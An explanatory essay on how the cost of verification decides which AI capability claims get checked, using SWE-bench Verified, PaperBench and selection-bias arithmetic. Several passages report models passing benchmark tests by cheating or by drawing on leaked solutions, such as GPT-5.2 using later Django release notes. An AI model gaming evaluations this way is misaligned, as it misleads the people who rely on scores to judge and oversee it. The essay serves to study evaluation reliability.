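# How the cost of verification decides which AI capability claims get checked

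## What a capability claim is and what checking one involves

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a task, cannot do it, or does it reliably. AI companies make such claims with almost every model they release, and customers, researchers and governments use them to judge how fast the technology is moving. Some claims take seconds to check and others take months of expert work, so people may check the quick ones and leave the rest, which could make the public record of AI progress less reliable.

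On 11 December 2025, the AI company OpenAI released a language model called GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) includes an ordinary capability claim, that the model scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Taken at face value, this score means the model solved about 400 of them.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change to the code. A program then applies the change and runs tests that the model never sees. These include tests that failed before the human programmers' fix and should now pass, and tests that passed all along and should still pass. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing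 SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older, larger benchmark, with three developers assigned to each task, and their verdicts ruled out 68.3% of them. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from the remainder.

A model does this work as an agent, which means it acts in many steps rather than giving a single reply. It opens files, runs commands, reads the results and tries again. The software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results is called a scaffold (many engineers call it a harness). A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the final change. Anthropic calls this a "trial" and runs several per task because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next.

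The 80.0% is therefore the score of a model inside a particular scaffold with particular settings. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, lists its results by that whole combination. It also reports results for three models run under three scaffolds each. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for one model and 7.5 points for another.

### What an outsider needs

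OpenAI's figure is a first-party result, meaning that the system's developer reported it. A third-party result comes from anyone else. Suppose a third party wants to reproduce OpenAI's result.

To check OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified, an outsider first needs the same model. Anyone can pay to use GPT-5.2 over the internet, but OpenAI ran its benchmarks in what it called a research environment, whose output may differ slightly from the product's. The outsider also needs the same tasks, which are public, but some don't run on every computer. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, uses only 484 of the 500 tasks. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page notes that OpenAI scored an earlier model, GPT-5, on 477. OpenAI didn't say how many tasks it used for GPT-5.2, but this probably matters little. Epoch AI estimates that its own 16 exclusions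 could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and in practice by far less.

The scaffold is a bigger obstacle, because OpenAI did not describe the one it used. In a separate essay on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI reported that switching scaffolds alone changes scores on this benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. According to the SWE-bench site, even results from the first and second generations of the benchmark team's own simple scaffold are not necessarily comparable.

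Checking a claim also requires knowing the settings used. OpenAI disclosed that it used the maximum "reasoning effort", which governs how much a model works through a problem before it answers, but not how many rollouts per task it used to produce the score. Such gaps are normal. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked some 100,000 published results for the handful of details that a minimal repetition would require. At least one was missing in 96.5% of cases, and every result from agent benchmarks lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

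The outsider also needs money for the runs and someone to read what the model did. The hidden tests return a pass or a fail automatically, but a model can pass by cheating or fail because of a faulty installation. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history from the test machine, because that history contains the human programmers' solution. A tester who skipped those steps would get a higher score and might not find out why.

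One third party, the model-testing company Vals AI, has run GPT-5.2 on all 500 tasks. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page lists the model at 75.8%, or 379 tasks. Vals AI gives every model the same bare scaffold and mostly leaves the settings at the provider's defaults. That is a sensible way to compare models, but OpenAI was aiming for the best its model could do. The effort that goes into bringing out a model's best, through prompts, tools, extra attempts and computing, is known as elicitation, and the two scores reflect different amounts of it. The 4.2-point gap between them is not very suspicious, since a later model, GPT-5.5, scored 82.6%, 76.4% and 76.2% when Vals AI ran it in three different scaffolds.

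### The five parts of verification cost

A claim's verification cost is everything that a check consumes, and money for computing is only one part of it. In this case that part was modest, since Vals AI paid $1.45 per task, or about $725 for one pass through the benchmark. Testers cannot always predict even this expense. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), an audit of papers that introduced benchmarks, found that the original SWE-bench paper did not report running cost, the amount of text processed or running time.

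Expert labour is the work of people who can set up the test, read the rollouts and judge whether an answer is right. SWE-bench Verified automates most of the judging with hidden tests, but people may have to do all of it for a new mathematical proof or a medical diagnosis.

Time here means the wait for a result. GPT-5.2 took nearly eleven minutes per task in Vals AI's evaluation, which comes to about 89 hours if the tasks run one after another and much less if they run in parallel. Running tests in parallel can't similarly shorten the wait to check a claim about what a drug candidate does in patients.

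Access covers whatever only the developer can grant, such as an unreleased model, an internal scaffold or the raw logs. Unlike the other parts, access is often not for sale to outsiders, as with OpenAI's research environment.

Risk is the harm that may follow from running or publishing the test. A test of whether a model can break into computer networks might do damage if the model succeeds. Publishing a test can also ruin it, because AI companies train their models on text from the public internet, and a task posted there with its solution may end up in the training data, as has happened with SWE-bench Verified.

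### Repeating a score and testing the test

If a third party got everything on the list and scored exactly 80.0%, the re-run would be successful. A re-run is another party's repetition of a published test to try to reproduce the score. This one would establish that GPT-5.2, with that setup, passes the hidden tests on 400 tasks. Finding out whether passing those tests amounts to being good at software engineering requires a benchmark audit, which examines the test's tasks, answer key, scoring and leaks.

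In its announcement, OpenAI reported scores on SWE-bench Verified and a harder benchmark, then wrote that the results translate into a model that can more reliably debug production code, implement feature requests and refactor large codebases (reorganise existing code without changing what it does). *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) had examined the benchmark's 500 tasks. An experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. An Amazon analysis cited in the paper classed 87% as bug fixes and 4% as refactorings, so this benchmark's support for the refactoring claim comes from about twenty tasks.

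The test also had faults that no re-run would have exposed. In February 2026, some ten weeks after announcing the 80.0%, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, an audit of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In one, the hidden tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning drew on details from the release notes of a later Django version. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could recite parts of some tasks or their solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised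 other developers to do the same.

The severity of the flaws is still open to debate. Brand and Denain had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid. OpenAI's figure amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and it described them as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. Yet by September 2026 the top model on Vals AI's list had reached 97%. That leaves at most fifteen failures, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Either the newest models have learned what the hidden tests check for, or the engineers judged the tasks too harshly. Running the benchmark again would not show which, because it would only produce another 97%.

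Readers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a company's score is right because the benchmark is sound. Reuel and colleagues distinguish the two in their scheme, rating whether a reader could repeat a result separately from whether the documentation explains what the result means.

### Confirmed, refuted, unresolved

A claim is confirmed if an adequate check supports it, refuted if an adequate check contradicts it, and unresolved otherwise. A check is adequate if its conditions are close enough to the claimed ones for its result to count for or against the claim. Vals AI's 75.8% result is not an adequate check of OpenAI's claimed 80.0%, and was never meant to be one, so the claim remains unresolved on that evidence.

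If Vals AI had scored 81% with its bare scaffold, most people would have accepted OpenAI's number. A lower score does not show that the number is wrong, because OpenAI can always attribute the gap to its better scaffold. A developer's score is therefore harder to refute when it discloses less about its set-up.

An unresolved claim may still be true, as a case involving OpenAI's smaller models shows. In August 2025 the company released gpt-oss-20b, a model small enough to run on a home computer, with a published score of 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified. It did not disclose the scaffold or tools used to get that score. The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, had a published score of 62.4% but scored 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. A reader might understandably conclude that OpenAI had inflated both published scores.

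*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) starts from the public logs of the larger model's failed runs. The model had called a tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, although the scaffold contained no such tool. Mavrin took this as a habit left over from training. He gave the smaller model prompts with no tools defined, recorded which tools it tried to call anyway, and rebuilt them. He also wrote a scaffold that used the message format from the model's training, which existing scaffolds had converted into a more common one. The resulting score was 60.4%. At a lower reasoning setting he got 53.3% against a published 53.2%, and on a mathematics test 91.7% against 90.4%. The matches are slightly less impressive because he knew the target numbers, but three matches with one scaffold are unlikely to be luck. To his knowledge, nobody had reproduced the results before. The claim had gone unresolved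 for more than half a year, although it was true as far as anyone can now tell.

The wording of a claim also affects what counts as an adequate check. One clean demonstration may be enough to show that a system *can* do something. Showing that it does so *reliably* requires repeated runs of each task, since a score of 80% could come from a model that always solves the same 400 tasks or from one that solves any given task four times in five. A rule-out claim, that a model lacks some capability, usually a dangerous one, is the hardest to check because a failed attempt may only show poor elicitation. According to OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the benchmark, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in a smaller SWE-bench set with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. A tester with only the early scaffold would have concluded that GPT-4 could barely do this work.

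### Two questions about cost

The suspicion about claims that are cheap or costly to check raises two questions. Does a higher verification cost reduce coverage, the share of claims of a given kind that someone has checked? If so, does the lower coverage bias the record, so that a person who reads only the checked claims gets a wrong idea of what AI systems can do?

Cost can limit which claims get checked without biasing the record. If claims that are expensive to check hold up about as often as cheaper ones, checking few of them leaves the record sparse but not biased. The record becomes biased when the unchecked claims differ from the checked ones in some way that matters, for example if companies exaggerate more when they expect nobody to check. This can happen even if every claim is true, because true claims about tasks that are expensive to test can go unchecked and be left out of the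 record.

Some evidence suggests that exaggeration is rare, at least where checking is easy. Epoch AI compared its own runs with published scores for models from eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Seven scores came from the developers and one from an outside tester whose figure the developer had endorsed. None differed from Epoch AI's result by more than chance would explain, and the largest gap was 2.8 points. But scores on GPQA Diamond are easy to check because it has only 198 multiple-choice questions and needs no scaffold, so a developer who inflated one would probably be caught. Accurate scores on it are therefore weak evidence about claims that cost a hundred times as much to check.

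## What different checks cost, and how far the price can be cut

The cost of a check depends first on what is being claimed. Showing that a model can do something takes one success. Measuring an average score takes a few hundred tasks, and showing that a model almost never fails takes hundreds of attempts at the same task. No fixed number of attempts can show that a model lacks an ability. The cost rises in roughly that order, even when the model and the price per attempt stay the same.

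### One success and an average score

Checking a single success costs only as much as inspecting the result. If a developer publishes a program that its model wrote, an outsider can run the program without paying for the model. Other successes take far longer to inspect. In OpenAI's PaperBench benchmark, an agent must write code from scratch to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found that a human expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. The attempt itself cost about $400 in model fees, so grading it probably cost more than producing it.

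A score such as 80% is an average of passes and fails, and it comes with a standard error. This is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a pass rate p and n tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

One pass-or-fail result has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the true pass rate. Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the square root of that is the standard error, in the same units as the score. For 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 points, so about 95% of such measurements would land within 3.5 points of the true figure.

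The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Narrowing it from 3.5 points to 1 point would take about 6,150 tasks and cost about $8,900 at the price per task that Vals AI paid for GPT-5.2. SWE-bench Verified doesn't have that many tasks.

The formula treats the tasks as a random draw from a larger pool. Scores from repeated runs on the same 500 tasks usually vary less than the formula predicts, and don't vary if the model solves the same 400 every time.

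Many published scores are too close to show reliably which model is better. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) compared the gaps between leading models' published scores with a margin of two standard errors. Of 64 pairs, 23% were either too close to separate or borderline. None of the three pairs on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, was clearly separated. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, differed by 5.7 points, less than the margin of 7.1.

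### Reliability, rare failures and absence

Suppose a company says that its model fails at some task less than 1% of the time. If the true failure rate were e, the chance of n successes in a row would be (1 − e) multiplied by itself n times. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below e must make n large enough to push that chance down to 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

This comes to 29 successes in a row for a failure rate of 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%, so each tenfold gain in reliability takes about ten times as many successes to demonstrate.

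At PaperBench's $400 per attempt, 299 attempts at one task would cost $119,600, excluding grading. A single failure would not refute the claim, but the tester would then need 473 attempts in total, costing $189,200, to reach the same confidence. These sums only illustrate the scale, because nobody has claimed such reliability on PaperBench, where OpenAI's o1 scored 24% at best in the standard 12 hours.

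Single-run scores can miss a good deal of unreliability. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a result from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs of a task. Nobody could have worked out the second figure from the first. An agent that always solved the same 60% of tasks would have stayed at 60%, while one with a 60% chance on every task would have fallen below 2%.

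The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars, with miles in place of rollouts. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the formula, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour.

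Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has now driven nearly that far. Its own safety analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June. That isn't quite enough to settle the question of deaths. The 275 million figure applies only if nobody dies, and one death would raise it to about 435 million. It also applies only if every mile tests the same driver, but a company that keeps updating its software changes the driver slightly with each update. More common events can be checked with far fewer miles. At the human injury rate that RAND used, 77 per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. Waymo therefore has ample data on injuries, and it reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

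Showing that a model *cannot* do something starts with the same formula in reverse. After 299 failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time. That may not be reassuring if the task is dangerous, because even with a success rate of 0.1%, someone who tries a thousand times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The 299 failures are also evidence about only one set-up, and a better scaffold can change the result, as it did for GPT-4. When Starace and colleagues kept agents from stopping early and prompted them to work piece by piece, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. A tester can't tell in advance which scaffold will work best, and each new one means starting the count again. The cost of ruling out a capability therefore has no natural limit, and a company has to decide for itself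 when it has tested enough.

### What testers have paid

The most detailed public cost figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models through the same agent benchmarks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report paying about $40,000 for 21,730 rollouts, or less than $2 each, covering nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. But they ran each combination of model and scaffold only once. Hugging Face multiplied the total by eight to estimate that eight runs of everything, enough to give some indication of reliability, would cost about $320,000.

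Costs also vary widely around the average. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) found from HAL's records that one task from a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost between $0.08 and $32, depending on the model and scaffold. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and reasoning, the median run cost $140 and the most expensive cost $2,829. More expensive runs did not reliably score higher. According to Hugging Face, one GAIA run that cost $2,828 got 28.5% of the questions right, while a different agent got 57.6% for $1,686.

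Some benchmarks cost more because the agent has to train other models as part of the task. MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and the agent gets 24 hours on a graphics processor for each. Renting the processor for those 1,800 hours costs about $2,700, and model fees roughly double that. Testing six models three times each would cost close to $100,000. PaperBench costs $400 for each of its 20 papers, or $8,000 in total, and an AI grader adds $66 per paper.

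The table also includes June 2026 prices that *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected from a public leaderboard. The leaderboard had run three leading models in the same scaffold.

| Test | What one run covers | Price of one run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 coding tasks | $715 to $935 | Shi and colleagues |
| GAIA | 165 research questions | $122 to $1,305 | Shi and colleagues |
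| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 coding tasks with images | $641 to $2,270 | Shi and colleagues |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning contests | about $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench, with AI grading | 20 research papers | about $9,300 | Starace and colleagues |

Prices for the newest models are available per task, not per run. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, divides the total cost of its set of benchmarks by the number of tasks. Its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google's new model cost $6.44 and took about 21 minutes per task in November. On the company's separate tests of coding agents, the price per task was $6.86 for the Google model and $15.47 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two coding benchmarks in the table worked out at between $1.24 and $4.39 per task in June, although their tasks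 were different. At $15.47 each, the 299 attempts needed to show a failure rate below 1% on one task would cost about $4,600. That is much less than the PaperBench figure, and a university group could afford it. Repeating this for a hundred different tasks would cost more than HAL's $320,000.

All these sums leave out labour. Before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take a week, and running it one task at a time could take several more weeks. Kapoor and colleagues cut both to hours by writing shared software and spreading the work over hundreds of rented machines. Comparing a model with people adds the cost of human baselines, which can exceed all the other costs combined.

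### Cheaper capabilities, dearer models

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen so quickly that many people expect the problem of costly verification to solve itself. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combines Epoch AI's records of benchmark runs with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on science, mathematics and coding tests fell by a factor of five to ten per year. The coding estimate is shaky, because it comes from 13 data points and its range runs from a modest rise in price to a 32-fold fall. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and estimates a fall by a factor of 13 per year since 2023.

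Gundlach and colleagues found that, over much the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the top score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. Both trends can hold at once because companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and the newest models get their results partly by producing many more tokens. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as many, the top score costs ten times as much.

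*Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a news report on Artificial Analysis's testing budget, says that running seven benchmarks cost $109 for GPT-4o, which answers directly, and $2,767 for o1, which first writes out a long chain of reasoning. It produced eight times as many tokens as GPT-4o, at about three times the price per token. Longer outputs were still raising costs in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task, 20% more than Fable 5. Anthropic had made it 75% cheaper for the model to reread text it had already processed, but Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as much as Fable 5.

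Falling prices make it cheaper every year to check a claim that AI can do some task, since any later model will do for the demonstration. Checking what one particular model scored stays about as expensive as it was on the day of its release, because someone has to run that model, and developers seldom reduce the price of a model they already sell. Gundlach and colleagues found just one such cut in their data. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reported in July that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, matched Fable 5's overall score at a 26% lower cost per task, but running Opus 5 wouldn't show whether Fable 5 got its own score.

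Waiting for tests to get cheaper leaves less time to prepare for a new ability. Cottier, in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, argues that such an ability soon becomes cheap enough for almost anyone to use, so people who want to prepare for it have to test the most expensive models early. He thinks doing this thoroughly might cost millions of dollars a year.

### Does a better model cost more to check?

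Rare failures take more attempts to find, so better models should in one sense be harder to check. Wang's *The Verification Tax* proves a version of this that is narrower than the title suggests. The theorem is about calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

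Wang proves that no method can estimate this gap, from tasks taken as they come, with an error that shrinks faster than about

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

Here m is the number of tasks with known answers, ε is the share the model gets wrong, and L limits how abruptly the gap can change as the stated confidence changes. Because of the cube root, halving the estimation error takes eight times as many tasks, compared with four times for an average score. With L set to 1, Wang's formula gives an estimation error of about 2.2 points for MMLU, a test of 14,042 general-knowledge questions. The margin of error for plain accuracy on the same test is 0.6 points.

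The "tax" appears when the tester wants precision to match the error rate. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, a calibration estimate that could be off by five points is useless, so the tester wants it to within about one point. Detecting a calibration gap as large as the error rate, ε, takes on the order of 1/ε tasks, and measuring it takes on the order of 1/ε². That means roughly 100 tasks to detect the gap and 10,000 to measure it for this model, or 1,000 and 1,000,000 for a model that is wrong 0.1% of the time. These figures are only orders of magnitude because the theorem leaves out constant factors.

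The proof assumes that the gap changes smoothly with confidence and that most of the model's confidence scores lie close to its true accuracy. It also assumes that the tester can't choose the tasks. A tester who can choose them based on the model's confidence needs only about 1/ε tasks for measurement as well, which in principle avoids much of the extra testing.

Wang's summary, that better models are harder to audit, also depends on wanting ever finer precision. At a fixed precision, the formula implies that better models are easier to audit, because a smaller ε makes the estimate more accurate. Most capability claims are about scores or failure rates, which don't involve stated confidence. The earlier formula applies to them, and a model that fails a tenth as often needs about ten times as many attempts, which is a substantial increase but much smaller than a hundredfold one.

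### Running fewer tasks

The most obvious way to save money is to leave out tasks that add little information. This works well for static tests, in which a model answers questions without taking actions. Hugging Face describes an analysis of HELM, a large collection of language tests, in which researchers cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. Another group reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. Models tend to differ on a small share of the questions, so the rest usually add little to what the tester already knows.

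Agent benchmarks can be cut much less because they usually start with dozens or hundreds of tasks instead of thousands, and each remaining task is a long and expensive rollout. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. Tasks that all agents pass or all fail can't distinguish between them, and a result is most informative when the chance of success is one half. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, a reduction that Hugging Face puts at a factor of 2 to 3.5.

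The method predicts how agents rank better than it predicts their scores. When Ndzomga tested it on agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, the best short versions still put about nine out of ten pairs of agents in the right order, but the share of the variation in full scores that they could predict fell from 90% to 65%. A short test can therefore support the claim that one agent beats another, but it is a poor check on an absolute claim, such as that a model scored 80%, and Ndzomga advises against using it for such claims. The method also needs five to fifteen full runs before it can start, and a big jump in ability may mean choosing the tasks again.

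Newer work shows that the savings vary widely between benchmarks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) looked for the smallest set of tasks that would preserve the ranking of agents that operate a computer. On the OSWorld benchmark, 50 of 295 tasks were enough, an almost sixfold saving and well above Hugging Face's range. On OSWorld2, it took 52 of 63 tasks, which saves little.

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, choose tasks without using earlier runs. Their most accurate method groups tasks by visible features, such as the software project and the length of the description, and then draws from each group in turn. For one OpenAI coding model on SWE-bench Verified, it picked 100 of the 500 tasks, cut the bill from $225 to $47 and missed the full score by 0.8 points. By the standard error formula, 100 tasks drawn at random would typically miss by three or four points,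 but about one draw in six would do as well as this, so the example is a little flattering. The method's results across ten benchmarks are better evidence, as it had the lowest median error on five of them.

Researchers still disagree about whether careful selection is worthwhile. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites a finding that simple random sampling remains hard to beat, especially for systems unlike those tested before. Ndzomga found that random sampling does well on average but can go badly wrong in a single draw. Both findings can be right, but a tester who can afford only one draw has more reason to worry about the second.

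Shi and colleagues instead shorten individual rollouts. They trained a program on thousands of past rollouts to predict from an agent's behaviour whether it would succeed, and stopped the run once the predicted outcome was likely enough. For example, an agent that keeps repeating the same edit and getting the same error message is very likely to fail. Stopping early saved 13% to 26% of the steps on three benchmarks and shifted agents' scores by one or two points on average. It also means that some results are predicted rather than observed. The predictions also worked for agents that the program had not seen, but they would be least reliable for a model that solves problems in a truly new way.

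None of these methods does much to cut the cost of checking claims about reliability. The 299 attempts are all at the same task, so there are no uninformative tasks to drop. Stopping rollouts early would cut the $119,600 by perhaps a quarter, but the predictions were right only 89% to 97% of the time, which is too inaccurate to find failures that happen once in a hundred attempts.

### AI graders

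When no simple program can score the work, using an AI grader saves far more than dropping tasks. PaperBench breaks its 20 papers into 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria. Starace and colleagues had a language model judge each criterion, then compared its verdicts with those of human experts on attempts at five papers. The grader's F1 score, which penalises both wrongful passes and wrongful fails, was 0.83. Random guessing scored 0.49, and perfect agreement would score 1. A stronger grader reached 0.84 but cost $830 per paper instead of $66, which would have made grading twice as expensive as producing the work.

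An accuracy of 83% means that about one verdict in six was wrong. Whether this matters depends on how many of the errors were wrong passes. If the grader wrongly passed one in six of the criteria that an agent had failed to meet, an agent that achieved nothing would still score about 17%. The weakest model scored only 2.6%, so the grader must have wrongly passed far fewer criteria than that on poor work. Its errors may matter more for better attempts, where more of the code looks plausible.

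The grader also depended on a great deal of human work. Each set of criteria took several weeks to write with the help of one of the paper's original authors, and the researchers could check the grader against the graded attempts. Wang proves that without such a reference, when a grader has only questions and a model's answers, any set of verdicts is compatible with the model being either well or badly calibrated, and the grader has no way to determine which. The proof assumes that the grader has no independent knowledge of the right answers, which is too pessimistic for most graders. The assumption fits best when a model produces work that neither the grader nor anyone else yet knows how to judge, which is also when a check matters most.

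OpenAI also offers a cheaper version of PaperBench in which the grader reads the agent's code but nobody runs it. This halves the cost of the rollouts to about $4,000 and cuts grading to $10 per paper. But o1 scored 43.4% on this version, against 24.4% on the full one, and its results on the two had a correlation of only 0.48. Much of the full version's cost goes to checking whether code that looks right reproduces the result, which it often doesn't.

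### Sharing the logs

A check is cheapest when someone else has already paid for the runs it relies on. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of all their HAL runs, 2.5 billion tokens of text, so anyone can read what each agent did without running it again. The methods of Ndzomga and of Shi and colleagues both depend on published results from earlier runs. Mavrin's reconstruction of OpenAI's undisclosed scaffold also began with public logs.

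Hugging Face argues that most testers pay to repeat runs that others have already done, because testers publish only a final score. It estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods of shortening tests combined. That seems too optimistic as a general rule, since using every result twice only halves the bill, and Ndzomga's filter saves about as much on many agent benchmarks. The estimate is more plausible for tests like MLE-bench and PaperBench, which nobody has found a good way to shorten.

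A reader of logs can find scoring errors and cheating, but has to trust that the logs are complete and that the tester didn't discard the bad runs. Most of HAL's benchmarks record only one attempt at each task, so their logs also can't show whether an agent would have succeeded eight times in a row.

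## How cost turns into a biased sample

Checking every capability claim would cost too much, so testers choose which ones to check. The record of checked results includes only those claims, so it can mislead even if every check is correct.

### When a check is worth its price

Scientists make a similar choice when they decide which published experiments to repeat. Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021), in *Deciding What to Replicate*, describe it with two quantities. V is the value of knowing for certain whether a claim is true. U is the current uncertainty, which runs from 0 for a claim that is certainly true or certainly false to 1 for a claim with even odds. Before a check the claim is worth V × (1 − U), since people can't do much with a claim they can't rely on. A perfect check would remove all the uncertainty and make it worth V. The gain from checking is therefore

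V − V × (1 − U) = V × U

and the check makes sense if this gain exceeds its cost.

A test can be too expensive to run, but high stakes or strong doubt can justify the price. Suppose a software company sees even odds that a model is as good as its developer claims, and would save $5,000 by knowing for certain. A $725 run of SWE-bench Verified is worth paying for, but a $9,300 run of PaperBench isn't. If the company is already fairly sure, with U at 0.1, the gain from knowing drops to $500 and neither test is worth it. If $100,000 depends on the answer, both tests are worth paying for.

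The formula somewhat overstates the gain from a check, because no real check removes all doubt. It also counts the benefit to science as a whole, while a tester pays the full cost and shares the benefit with thousands of readers. Testers will therefore stop sooner, so claims that are expensive to check probably go unchecked more often than the formula implies.

People who repeat experiments seldom mention cost as a reason for choosing them. Isager (2018), in *What to Replicate?*, read 85 reports of repeated experiments, most of them in psychology, and noted why the researchers had picked each one. Isager and colleagues later counted 68 reports that gave a reason. Of these, 52 mentioned the importance of the topic, 51 mentioned doubt about the finding, and only four mentioned low cost or feasibility. But a report exists only if somebody could afford to repeat the experiment, so the count can't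 show how many experiments were never repeated because they cost too much.

When a project lists its targets in advance, readers can better see which ones are missing from its results. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers and completed 50 of the experiments. The obstacles it describes had more to do with access than with money. The team could not design a single experiment from the published paper alone. For 68% of the experiments they could not get the original data, and for 32% the original scientists were no help or never replied. Access therefore did much to determine which experiments from these influential papers the team finished.

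### Two hundred claims

A made-up example shows how such choices affect the record. Suppose there are 200 claims about AI systems, 100 cheap to check and 100 costly. Testers check most of the cheap claims and few of the costly ones. Assume for now that the checks are always right and that, within each group, a claim's truth doesn't affect whether testers pick it.

| | Claims | True claims | Checks | Checks that confirm the claim |
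|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 100 | 80 | 90 | 72 |
| Costly | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 130 | 100 | 77 |

Of the checked claims, 77% are true, compared with 65% of all claims (130 out of 200). A reader who assumes the checked claims are typical will overestimate the share of true claims by 12 percentage points, even though nobody has made a mistake or hidden anything.

The record makes readers too optimistic only because the claims that are expensive to check are less often true. If 90% of them were true, the record would show 81% true when the real figure was 85%, and readers would be too pessimistic.

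With two groups of equal size, the error is

(difference in coverage × difference in truth rate) / (4 × average coverage)

which in the example is (0.8 × 0.3) / (4 × 0.5) = 0.12. Because the two differences multiply, the error disappears if either of them is zero. That happens if costly claims are true as often as cheap ones, or if testers check both kinds equally often.

The same reasoning works for any mix of claims. Claims that testers are more likely to check make up more of the record. On average, the error in the record is the covariance between a claim's chance of being checked and its truth (how far the two rise and fall together), divided by the average chance. Cost causes no bias exactly when this covariance is zero.

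### Patients who never get the definitive test

Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. To measure how accurate a new test is, they compare its results with a reference standard, the most reliable way to tell whether a patient has the disease. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes why many patients never get the reference standard. Angiography, the best method of finding blood clots in the lung, is so invasive that doctors now consider it unethical for low-risk patients. Some cancers need a tissue sample to confirm them, and if a scan finds nothing suspicious, the surgeon doesn't know where to take one. In a study of prostate screening, 145 of 1,000 men qualified for a biopsy, but 54 of them never had one, for unknown reasons.

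Patients who get the reference standard are often those who tested positive on the new test. Ill patients who tested negative then drop out of the study unnoticed, so the new test seems to catch a larger share of illness than it does.

True claims that are costly to check drop out of the record of AI progress in the same way. In the example, 50 of the 130 true claims (38%) are costly to check, but only 5 of the 77 confirmed claims (6%) are. Someone who read only the record would conclude that nearly everything AI systems can do is cheap to check.

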